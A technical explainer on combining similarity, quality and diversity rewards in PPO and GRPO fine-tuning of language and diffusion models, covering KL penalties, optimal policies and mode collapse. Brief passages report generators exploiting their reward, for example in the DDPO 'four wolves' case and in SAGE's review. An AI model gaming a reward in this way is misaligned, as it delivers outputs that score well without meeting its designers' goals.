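# Combining similarity, quality and diversity rewards in PPO fine-tuning of text and image generators

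## The three reward terms and how PPO uses them

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training text or image generators, after a neural network has learned from a large body of existing material. The network produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Researchers call the network at this stage the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for any prompt.

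Designers often want a generator's outputs to meet several goals. A paraphrasing tool, for example, should stay close to a reference answer, read well, and offer something new when the user asks again. A common solution is a composite reward, which is a weighted sum of a similarity term, a quality term and a diversity term. Designers often train the network on this reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or a close variant. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to GPT-2, an early large language model.

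### One PPO step for a text generator

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and PPO treats each token as a decision. In the usual formulation, which *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes, the state s_t is the prompt x plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token y_t, and a complete response y is one episode.

The step starts with sampling. The software keeps a copy π_old of the current policy and draws responses from it for a batch of prompts. It then scores each finished response, which gives R(x, y). That score arrives once, on the last token. Every token also carries a charge, the KL penalty, for moving its probability away from the value it had under the starting model π_0, the frozen copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning. The reward credited to token t is therefore

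r_t = −β · log( π_θ(y_t | s_t) / π_0(y_t | s_t) ), plus R(x, y) if t is the last token.

Here π_θ is the current policy with adjustable parameters θ, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, because the log ratio averages to that divergence over the policy's own samples. With β = 0.05, the value in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a token twice as likely under the policy as under the starting model incurs a penalty of 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. Fifty such tokens incur about 1.7, which is large compared with rewards scaled like those of Ziegler and colleagues, whose reward model had mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs.

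The next job is to work out the advantage A_t, which is how much better things went than expected. PPO trains a second network for this purpose, the value model V, which estimates from a state how much reward is still to come. The estimate of the advantage is

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …, with δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

Each δ is the forecast error at one token, calculated as the reward received plus the new forecast minus the old one. The factor γ discounts later rewards (Ziegler and colleagues set it to 1, so there is no discount), and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight later errors get for the current token.

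Then comes the update itself. Let ρ_t = π_θ(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t) be the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability at sampling time. PPO adjusts θ to raise the average over all tokens of

min( ρ_t · A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t ),

where clip forces the ratio into the stated interval and ε is typically 0.2. Take a token with a positive advantage. The objective grows as its probability rises, until the ratio reaches 1.2, and after that there is nothing more to gain from this batch. For a token with a negative advantage the gain stops at 0.8. If the ratio has drifted the wrong way, so that a good token has become less likely, the minimum picks the unclipped expression and the pull back stays at full strength. The software makes several passes over the same batch in this way, then discards it, takes a fresh copy as π_old and samples again.

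Clipping matters a good deal in practice. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or any penalty. They also tried replacing clipping with a KL penalty, and the best setting reached 0.74. Like clipping, that penalty limits how far the policy moves in one update, because it measures distance from π_old, the policy just before the update. The KL penalty in language-model work measures distance from π_0, so it limits how far the policy ends up from where it began.

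Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for including the KL penalty, which is weighted by β. It acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy from putting all its probability on a few outputs. It also keeps the policy close to the kind of outputs people had judged, where the reward model is still reliable. And in their tasks of continuing a text in a given style, labellers judged only the style, so the penalty was needed to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty therefore encourages some diversity and some quality even without an explicit diversity term. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each output a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(R/β).

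Choosing β is partly trial and error. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tried four values between 0.01 and 0.05 and settled on a lower one, 0.0325, for its larger reward models. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different distances from the starting model. In some experiments they therefore set a target distance and had a controller adjust β by at most 2% per update to maintain it.

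### GRPO: a group average in place of the value model

The value model is expensive, being typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only score arrives on the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops it. For each prompt the software samples a group of G outputs from π_old, scores them as R_1 to R_G, and sets

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G),

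where std is the standard deviation. Every token of output i receives the same advantage A_i, and the clipped update goes ahead as before. Suppose four outputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The output that scored 3 gets no push at all, even though 3 might be an excellent score on some absolute scale. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would teach the policy nothing, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out for mathematics problems that all of the samples solve or none do.

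GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts it directly in the objective, using the per-token estimate π_0/π_θ − log(π_0/π_θ) − 1, which is never negative. In PPO, multiplying every reward weight by ten makes the KL penalty ten times weaker relative to the reward. In GRPO, the division by the standard deviation cancels the factor of ten, so the balance with the KL penalty doesn't change. That division also causes problems when a reward has several terms.

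*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question with β = 0.04. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), large groups are common with GRPO because an output's advantage is calculated entirely relative to the other outputs for the same prompt. This is convenient for a diversity term because GRPO already generates a set of outputs for each prompt.

### The same update for images

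Most image generators of the past few years are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little of it at each of several dozen steps. PPO needs probabilities, but it is infeasible to compute the probability that a diffusion model assigns to a finished image. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by treating each denoising step as a decision. The state is the prompt c, the step number t and the partly denoised image x_t. The action is the slightly less noisy image x_{t−1}. The policy is p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c), a Gaussian distribution whose probabilities are easy to compute exactly. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is r(x_0, c), the score of the finished image.

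With that translation, the clipped update carries over almost unchanged. Denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO) used 50 denoising steps, 256 images per round and a clip range of 0.0001, two thousand times tighter than PPO's usual 0.2. Black and colleagues used no value model and standardised rewards with a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt, which is close to what GRPO later did with a single group. They also used no KL penalty, and inspected the images to choose the last checkpoint before they began to deteriorate.

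In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently formulated the same decision problem but included the KL penalty. Their objective multiplies the reward by a weight α and subtracts β times the KL divergence from the starting model at each denoising step. They proved that the sum of these per-step divergences is an upper bound on the divergence between the two models' finished images, so penalizing the steps limits that divergence too. Their basic update has no clipping, so DPOK is related to PPO but is not an instance of it. Black and colleagues reported that DDPO, without any KL penalty, scored higher on DPOK's four test prompts. For one of those prompts, "four wolves in the park", a separate aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward queries, which suggests that the policy had started to exploit the reward.

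Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO brought GRPO to image models in 2025. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 such papers since the middle of that year. Many current image generators use flow matching, in which the path from noise to picture is deterministic, so there are no step probabilities to raise or lower. Flow-GRPO creates them by adding a small random disturbance to each step. It then gives every step the same advantage, computed from the finished picture, although early steps fix the layout and late ones only the detail. On GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and place, it raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 0.63 to 0.95, in figures that *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) reproduces. Liu and colleagues print the starting model in the denominator of the clipped ratio, but the argument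 for clipping only works if the denominator is the policy that produced the samples, as in *DeepSeekMath*.

### Similarity

A similarity term compares an output with a reference, a text or image that serves as a model answer. For text, the oldest measures count shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU, from machine translation, is the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in the reference, usually combined over lengths one to four, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. ROUGE, from summarisation, instead measures the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. Researchers used both as reinforcement learning rewards well before they applied PPO to language models.

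Counting shared words misses synonyms. Embedding measures try to fix this by using a neural network to turn the two texts into vectors u and v, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, u·v / (|u||v|). BERTScore does something similar word by word. Black and colleagues used BERTScore to train an image generator by having a vision-language model describe each generated picture and rewarding the overlap in meaning between that description and the prompt.

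Image similarity usually means the cosine similarity between embeddings from CLIP or DINO. CLIP was trained to match pictures to their captions, so its embeddings reflect what a caption would mention, and two different terriers can have very similar embeddings. DINO was trained on images without captions and tends to capture more of what distinguishes one terrier from another. That is a reason to prefer DINO when the output should show the customer's own dog, while CLIP suits projects that only need the right kind of subject.

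### Quality

A quality term scores one output by itself. The most common version for text is a learned preference model. For InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a network r learned to reproduce the ranking by minimising

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

over all pairs, where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the other one, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference between two scores is then the log odds that a person prefers the first: a lead of 1 point means about a 73% chance. Only differences have meaning, so the zero point is arbitrary and designers have to fix it by hand. The score is also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted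 the choices of labellers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy.

Fluency scores usually rest on perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a language model gives to each token. Text with low perplexity is predictable, which often means it is fluent, but it may also consist of stock phrases. *Texygen* (2018), a benchmarking platform for text generators, found a related problem with a grammar-based score, which tended to favour models that had collapsed onto a few sentence patterns. For images, the LAION aesthetics predictor is a linear layer on top of CLIP embeddings, trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. The highest-rated images were mostly artworks, and when Black and colleagues used the predictor as a reward, their model shifted from naturalistic pictures of animals to artistic drawings. Where a task has a right answer, as in mathematics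 or counting objects, a correctness check can replace all of these scores.

### Diversity

The simplest diversity measure is distinct-n, the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of each output with all the other outputs as references, so a low value means high diversity. BLEU alone can miss a lack of diversity. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that a generator that produces the same sentence from the target corpus every time gets a perfect BLEU score. Such a generator would also get the highest possible Self-BLEU, which would show that its outputs are not diverse. Self-BLEU depends heavily on the choice of n. In *Texygen*, one baseline scored 0.916 with word pairs and 0.408 with runs of up to five words. Distinct-n and Self-BLEU both measure only surface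 variation, so ten rewordings of one idea look diverse.

Embedding-based measures start from distances between outputs. Mean pairwise distance averages over all pairs. Nearest-neighbour distance (or Chamfer distance) averages each output's distance to the single output closest to it. The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, takes the n × n matrix K of similarities between outputs, with ones on the diagonal, finds the eigenvalues λ_1 to λ_n of K/n, and computes

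exp( −Σ λ_i · log λ_i ).

The result can be read as the effective number of different outputs. It ranges from 1, when all outputs are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common.

These measures can disagree sharply. For example, eight outputs might form two groups of four identical texts, with similarity 0 between the groups. If distance is 1 minus similarity, 16 of the 28 pairs are at distance 1 and 12 are at distance 0, so the mean pairwise distance is 4/7, or 0.57. Eight outputs that all lie exactly 4/7 from one another have the same mean. But the nearest-neighbour distance is 0 for the first set and 0.57 for the second, and the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 5.3 for the second. If the mean is the reward, a policy gets the same reward for two texts repeated four times as for eight different texts.

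In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), Su, Wegmann and colleagues tested whether 21 diversity measures could correctly rank collections of 10,000 items. Only one aspect of diversity changed at a time (the number of categories, how evenly the items fill them, or how far apart the categories lie). On sentences from Wikipedia, the average rank correlations were 0.88 for graph entropy, a measure computed on a network of linked embeddings, 0.82 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. A training group holds perhaps 8 to 64 outputs, far fewer than these collections, so the exact ranking may not carry over to rewards, although the arithmetic of the two clumps does.

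Another approach is to count how many really different answers a set contains. *NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark for the variety of language models' answers, uses a classifier to decide whether two outputs are equivalent. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that this classifier was trained on 1,000 of 1,100 hand-labelled pairs of outputs. The score, distinct_k, is the number of equivalence classes among k outputs. It is easy to interpret, but it takes only whole-number values and is affected by the classifier's mistakes.

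### The weighted sum, and why diversity is a different sort of term

The general composite reward is

R = w_s·S + w_q·Q + w_d·D,

where S, Q and D are the similarity, quality and diversity scores and the w's are the weights. The written coefficients are only nominal weights. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, the LAION score from 1 to 10 and the Vendi score from 1 to the size of the set, so three coefficients of 1 do not give the terms equal influence. What counts is how much each weighted term varies among the outputs that the algorithm compares. The share of the training signal that a term has in practice is its effective weight. A term that gives every output in the group the same score has an effective weight of zero, whatever its coefficient. Some GRPO variants standardise each term within the group before adding them up, which removes the differences in scale.

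S and Q are functions of a prompt and one output, but D is a function of a set of outputs, so it has to be converted into a reward for each output. Suppose four outputs together have a Vendi score of 2.5. Adding 2.5 to each output's reward has no effect under GRPO, because it also raises the group mean by 2.5, and GRPO subtracts that mean from each reward. A PPO value model would not cancel the shared reward exactly, but a duplicate and the original would still receive the same diversity reward, so the policy would get no signal about which outputs had increased diversity.

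So the designer has to divide the credit among the outputs, and each way of doing so has side effects. For example, if diversity is measured by the number of classes, a set of four outputs in which a, b and c are equivalent and d is different scores 2. One rule rewards each output by how much the set's score would fall without it. Output d then gets 1 and the others get 0, which is sensible here, but if another output were equivalent to d, every output would get 0 and there would be no signal. Another rule splits one point equally among the members of each class, so a, b and c get a third each and d gets 1. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) describes a third rule, used in NoveltyBench's quality score, which goes through the outputs in order and gives 0 to any that repeats an earlier class. Used as a reward, this rule would give a full credit and b none for an equivalent text, purely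 because a came first. If diversity is measured by distances, a simpler choice is to give each output its average distance from the other outputs, or its distance from the nearest one.

Under any of these rules, the reward for a given sentence can also change during training. Its S and Q stay the same as long as the scoring models are fixed, but its D depends on what else the policy is producing at the time. An unusual phrasing that gets a high D will stop getting it once the policy has learned to use that phrasing every time. A system that draws only one output per prompt has no other outputs to compare it with, so it would need to sample more or store earlier outputs.

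### Reference example, starting model and source text

Papers often use the word "reference" for two unrelated things. A reference example is a text or image that outputs are supposed to resemble, and S measures the resemblance. In most papers on PPO and GRPO, the "reference model" is the starting model, and the KL penalty measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. This penalty doesn't depend on the reference example. An output that was already likely under the starting model gets a small penalty even if it shares no words with the reference example, while a perfect copy of the example can get a large penalty if it was very unlikely under the starting model.

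Tasks such as paraphrasing and summarisation also have a source text, and some projects reward difference from the source and call it diversity. Like S and Q, this reward scores a single output, so it needs no division of credit. It doesn't discourage repetition, because a policy that returns the same rewording every time still gets its full score. Difference from the source is also separate from quality and from similarity to a reference. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on human preferences with a KL penalty, and the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Their summaries still got reasonable ROUGE scores against human-written references and pleased the labellers, perhaps because checking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy.

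### A worked example

Suppose the source sentence is "The committee postponed the vote until Monday", the reference example is "The panel delayed the vote until Monday", and the policy has produced three candidates. S is the share of the reference's seven words that the candidate recovers, a simple form of ROUGE. Q is an assumed preference-model score from 0 to 1, given in the table. D is the candidate's average distance from the other two, where the distance between two sentences is 1 minus the fraction of their combined distinct words that appear in both.

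| Candidate | S | Q | D | R with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | R with weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The panel delayed the vote to Monday. | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| B: The panel moved the vote to Monday. | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| C: Members will now vote on Monday. | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

The weights are listed in the order similarity, quality, diversity. A wins when most of the weight is on similarity, and C wins when most of it is on diversity, even though C has the lowest quality score and no longer makes clear that anyone postponed anything. B has the best quality score but wins under neither weighting. A and B differ by a single word, which lowers both their diversity scores. If the policy had not produced A, B's D would have been 0.80, the same as C's, and B would have beaten C under the second weighting as well, by 0.79 to 0.69.

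Under GRPO, the first weighting gives advantages of 0.88, 0.52 and −1.40, so the update makes A and B more likely and C less likely. The second gives −0.96, −0.42 and 1.38. The raw rewards span only 0.07 in the second case, against 0.35 in the first, but the updates are about equally strong because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. PPO would subtract the KL penalty from these totals before comparing them. C leads B by 0.051 under the second weighting. With β = 0.05, that lead disappears once training has multiplied C's probability by a factor about 2.8 times as large as B's.

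## Mathematical analysis of what a weighted reward asks for

In the paraphrase example, changing the weights changed which of the three samples scored highest. Similar arithmetic can find the probability distribution over outputs that maximizes the objective for a given reward, which is where perfect training would end. Real runs stop early and use noisy samples, so they may never reach this optimum, but it shows which way a set of weights pushes the policy.

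### Without a KL penalty

Suppose that the reward depends on one output at a time, as similarity and quality do, and that β is 0. The objective is then the policy's average reward, Σ π(y)·R(y). An average can't exceed its largest value, so the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), a comparison of training methods for language models, describes mode collapse as a risk of this setting for the same reason. If several outputs tie for the highest score, every split of the probability among them is equally good, so the objective doesn't favor an even one.

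A small change of weights can therefore switch the best policy from always writing one output to always writing another. Paraphrase A scored 0.86 on similarity and 0.70 on quality, and paraphrase B scored 0.71 and 0.80. With weights of 0.38 on similarity and 0.62 on quality, B has the higher total, so the best policy writes B every time. With weights of 0.44 and 0.56, it writes A every time. The switch happens at a similarity weight of about 0.41. No weights make a mixture of A and B better than both always writing A and always writing B.

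Some compromises never get the highest weighted reward, whatever the weights. Suppose one output has similarity 1.0 and quality 0.1, another has 0.1 and 1.0, and a third has 0.5 on both. None of them beats another on both scores, so all three are on the Pareto front of single outputs. But for any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the extreme outputs totals 0.55 or more, while the balanced output always totals 0.5. A designer who wants the balanced output therefore can't get it by adjusting the weights.

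### The optimum with a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the objective for one prompt is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·R(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / π_0(y) ).

The reward R(y) equals β·log exp(R(y)/β), so it can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / [π_0(y)·exp(R(y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Let Z be its sum over all outputs and define

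π*(y) = π_0(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Then J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and maximising the penalised reward means matching π* as closely as possible.

The result is older than language-model fine-tuning with PPO. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016) used the version with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, and called the optimum the exponentiated payoff distribution. The most useful form for choosing weights is the ratio between two outputs, because Z cancels:

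π*(y_1) / π*(y_2) = [π_0(y_1) / π_0(y_2)] · exp( (R(y_1) − R(y_2)) / β ).

For a composite reward, R/β is (w_s/β)·S + (w_q/β)·Q, plus any other terms. The optimum therefore depends only on the ratios of the weights to β, and doubling every weight and β leaves it unchanged. Three weights and β give only three free parameters, so a search that varies all four will repeat equivalent settings.

A difference in reward has an exponential effect on the relative probability of two outputs. If the starting model gives two outputs equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward output ends up e times as likely (about 2.7) at a penalty weight of β = 0.1. At β = 0.05 the factor is 7.4. At β = 0.001 it is e^100, or about 3 × 10^43, so in practice the lower-reward output never appears. Noise in a reward model can easily produce a gap of 0.1, so when the penalty is weak, that noise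 can determine which output the tuned model produces.

When two outputs earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the starting model. If the starting model writes one correct answer 15 times as often as another, the ratio stays at 15 to 1 for every positive β. Weakening the penalty raises the total share of correct answers without changing that ratio.

When one output has a higher reward but another is more likely under the starting model, the policy favors the higher-reward output only if β is below the reward gap divided by the gap in log probability. For example, suppose a close copy of the reference example has a weighted reward 0.5 higher than an ordinary answer, but is e^20 times less likely under the starting model. The two become equally likely at β = 0.5/20 = 0.025. At β = 0.05, the similarity reward will have little effect here, and doubling its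 weight would make the two outputs equally likely.

These formulas fit PPO better than GRPO, which divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 becomes a gap of 1. With *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, the probability ratio between two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model would then be about e^25 instead of e^2.5. The effective strength of the penalty also varies from prompt to prompt, because the standard deviation does.

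### Collapse as the correct solution

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues from these ratios that loss of diversity is often the correct solution to the problem that designers pose, so better optimisation or more computing power wouldn't prevent it. They call an optimum multimodal if all high-reward outputs have high probability. They show that the optimum isn't multimodal in two common situations, when rewards vary and β is small, and when rewards are equal but the starting model favours some outputs over others.

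A simulation tested the crossover formula on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs. One group of good outputs had reward 0.75 and log probability −4.05 under the starting model, and another had reward 1.0 and log probability −5.95. The formula gives a crossover at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the policy gave more probability to the lower-reward group at β = 0.15 and to the higher-reward group at β = 0.10.

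Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the optimum is flat across all good outputs. The designer sets a threshold τ for "good". In each batch the software picks an anchor z, the good output that the starting model finds most likely. Outputs below the threshold keep their reward. Every good output y gets

R(z) + β · ( log π_0(z) − log π_0(y) ).

Putting this into the formula for π* cancels π_0(y), so every good output gets the same probability as the anchor. The correction can be tiny: for the two correct answers at 15 to 1, with β = 0.01, the rarer one's reward rises from 1 to 1.027. MARA needs no measure of distance between outputs, but it removes any distinction in quality above τ. It also gives the largest bonus to outputs that are least likely under the starting model. Reward models are less reliable on such outputs, so a nonsensical text that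 the reward model wrongly scored highly could get a large bonus.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA in three settings:

- **Random digits.** They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, for a random integer that is either 1 or 2, and paid 1 for any valid answer. Under ordinary KL-penalised policy-gradient training, all but one of the runs, across several values of β and several random seeds, ended up giving a single answer. With MARA, many runs gave the two digits about equally often.
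- **Open-ended questions.** They trained Qwen3-1.7B with an algorithm in the style of RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares each output with others for the same prompt. On a second reward model that played no part in training, RLOO scored 1.28, GRPO 1.32, MARA 1.45 and a MARA variant with a different KL penalty 1.60, with standard errors of about 0.1. The average number of distinct answers was 3.88, 3.96, 4.14 and 4.62, with standard errors of about 0.25. Diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, did not improve.
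- **Drug-like molecules.** They added MARA to REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for molecule generators. On a task called SYNTH, the number of different high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834, and broader measures of structural variety stayed about the same.

The digit task gives strong support, while the gains elsewhere are modest. The two digits earn equal rewards, so the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio between them. Most runs collapsed onto 1, the digit the starting model preferred. The optimum alone doesn't explain a complete collapse, which probably comes from small differences building up during training.

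### The case that a KL penalty preserves diversity

Other theoretical work argues that the KL penalty protects diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that if the starting model gives every output some probability, the trained policy will too, and so cannot collapse. The premise is right, but the conclusion depends on counting any positive probability as coverage, even a probability of e^−100, at which an output will in practice never be sampled.

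*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats planning as finding a path through a network of nodes, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. It analyses the basic policy gradient method, on which PPO and GRPO build, and assumes that the model's choice of next node depends only on the current node and the target.

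Wang and colleagues first analyze training without a KL penalty, after the policy has stopped making mistakes. Every sampled path then earns a reward of 1, and each update makes that path slightly more likely. These updates cancel on average, but their randomness tends to move the policy away from a uniform distribution over valid steps. They prove that the expected distance from that distribution never shrinks. In their experiments, a one-layer network on a 100-node graph kept perfect training accuracy while its outputs became less varied, until it produced only one path for each pair of endpoints. This drift depends on rewarding correct paths without subtracting an average reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so a group of entirely correct outputs causes no drift, though groups with some mistakes still move the policy.

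Wang and colleagues find that, with the penalty, the policy converges to one where each surviving step's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(p/λ), where p is the chance that the step leads to a valid path and λ is their symbol for the penalty's coefficient. This is essentially the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues use. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a larger coefficient preserved more distinct paths but lowered training accuracy.

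The two papers agree on the formula but compare the penalised policy with different baselines. Wang and colleagues use an unpenalised policy that has drifted to a single answer, so the penalty appears to protect diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues use even coverage of all good outputs, which the penalised policy falls short of. The penalty preserves diversity only when good outputs have nearly equal rewards relative to β and the starting model already produces a range of them. Composite rewards often break the first condition, because good outputs rarely have equal word-overlap or preference scores. To keep a reward gap of 0.1 from making one good output more than ten times as likely as another, β must be at least 0.1/ln 10, or about 0.043.

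Some researchers have changed the penalty instead. The usual KL penalty averages the log ratio over the policy's outputs, while the "forward" version averages over the starting model's. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that this choice is a neglected way to limit diversity collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the forward penalty has the optimum β·π_0(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This optimum also preserves the starting ratio between equally good outputs, but outputs with slightly lower rewards lose far less probability. For example, if two outputs are equally likely under the starting model, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and β = 0.001, the second gets about 0.5% of the probability, compared with effectively none under the usual penalty. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to weaken, replace or remove the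 penalty and finds a recurring trade-off in which coverage widens but training often becomes unstable, with reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single attempt.

### What an explicit diversity term buys

An invented example with three outputs shows the effect of including diversity in the reward. Outputs A, B and C have quality 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and any two different outputs are at distance 1. The objective is the expected quality of a sample plus λ times the expected distance between two independent samples, with no KL penalty.

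Start with A and B alone, and let a be A's share. The expected quality is a + 0.9·(1 − a), and two samples differ with probability 2a(1 − a). Setting the derivative to zero gives

0.1 + λ·(2 − 4a) = 0, so a = 0.5 + 0.025/λ.

At λ = 0.05 the formula gives a = 1. At or below that value, the best policy produces A every time, and the diversity term has no effect on the result. Above it, the probability of B rises quickly as λ increases.

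When all three outputs are available, every output in use must have the same marginal value, which is its quality minus 2λ times its share. While only A and B are in use, this value is 0.95 − λ. C comes into use when the value falls below 0, which happens when λ exceeds 0.95.

| λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Expected quality | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
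| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.40 | 0.175 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The diversity term works as intended when λ is between 0.05 and 0.95. Nearly all the benefit comes in the first half of that range, and above 0.95 the policy produces a lot of worthless output for a little more variety. The useful range is narrower if the good outputs resemble each other. If A and B are paraphrases at distance 0.5, and C is off-topic at distance 1 from both, the range shrinks to between 0.1, above which B appears, and 0.63, above which C does too.

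How the software assigns credit also changes these numbers. In a pair of samples, each one contributes to its own distance and to the other's. If a sample's reward is its quality plus λ times its own average distance from the others, the second contribution is left out, and training settles where the full objective would with λ/2. The policy then collapses entirely onto A at a nominal λ of 0.1, and it gives C no probability until λ reaches 1.9. Two projects that use the same nominal λ can therefore be training toward quite different policies.

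Unlike the distance term, a KL penalty toward a uniform starting model, which is equivalent to an entropy bonus, leaves some probability on worthless outputs. Making A one and a half times as likely as B requires λ = 0.25 with the distance term, which leaves C at zero. With the KL penalty, it requires β of about 0.25, which gives C about 1% of the samples. If there were a thousand worthless outputs instead of one, the KL penalty would give them 91% of the samples in total, while the distance term would still exclude them all. Real starting models put much less probability on nonsense than a uniform one does, which is one reason the KL penalty works as well as it does.

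Multiplying quality by diversity gives C no reward, but *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) shows that such products can rank imperfect policies badly. Suppose A and B have quality 1, C has quality 0, and each sample's reward is its quality times its expected distance from another sample. A policy that always writes A gets an average reward of 0 because its samples never differ. A policy that writes C 80% of the time, and A and B 10% each, averages 0.18. An even split between A and B is still the best policy, but before training reaches it, the reward can be higher for a mostly useless policy than for a perfectly accurate one.

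### Dividing the reward by an outcome's probability

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path of training as well as its end point. They study a simplified policy that picks one of K outcomes directly, with probabilities p_i that come from adjustable scores through the softmax function. Training on the average reward follows the rule

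d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j,

where a_i is the advantage of outcome i. An outcome's probability multiplies its own update because the policy samples common outcomes more often. Two equally good outcomes have the same advantage, so the more common one pulls ahead.

If two correct answers start with shares of 50% and 40%, and wrong answers (treated as one outcome) with 10%, the rule eventually drives the second correct answer's share toward zero. But the pull weakens as mistakes disappear, because the advantages shrink too. By the time the first answer reaches 90%, the wrong answers have fallen to about 0.004%. Collapse between equally good answers is therefore slow in this idealised setting, and sampling noise may matter more in real runs. Sinha and colleagues state that the rule holds regardless of the entropy bonus or KL penalty. But their proof differentiates only the average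 reward, and a KL penalty also pulls the policy toward the optimum π*, where equally good outputs keep a fixed ratio.

They correct this by dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome, which cancels the multiplier. They prove that the simplified policy then converges to probabilities proportional to reward, p_i = r_i / Σ r_k. In the three-output example, A would get 53%, B 47% and C 0%, with no λ to tune. The proof assumes exact probabilities, non-negative rewards and no KL penalty.

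The result depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 1 to all three quality scores would change the shares to 41%, 39% and 20%, although this shift would not affect ordinary policy-gradient training. This is a problem for learned preference scores because their zero is arbitrary.

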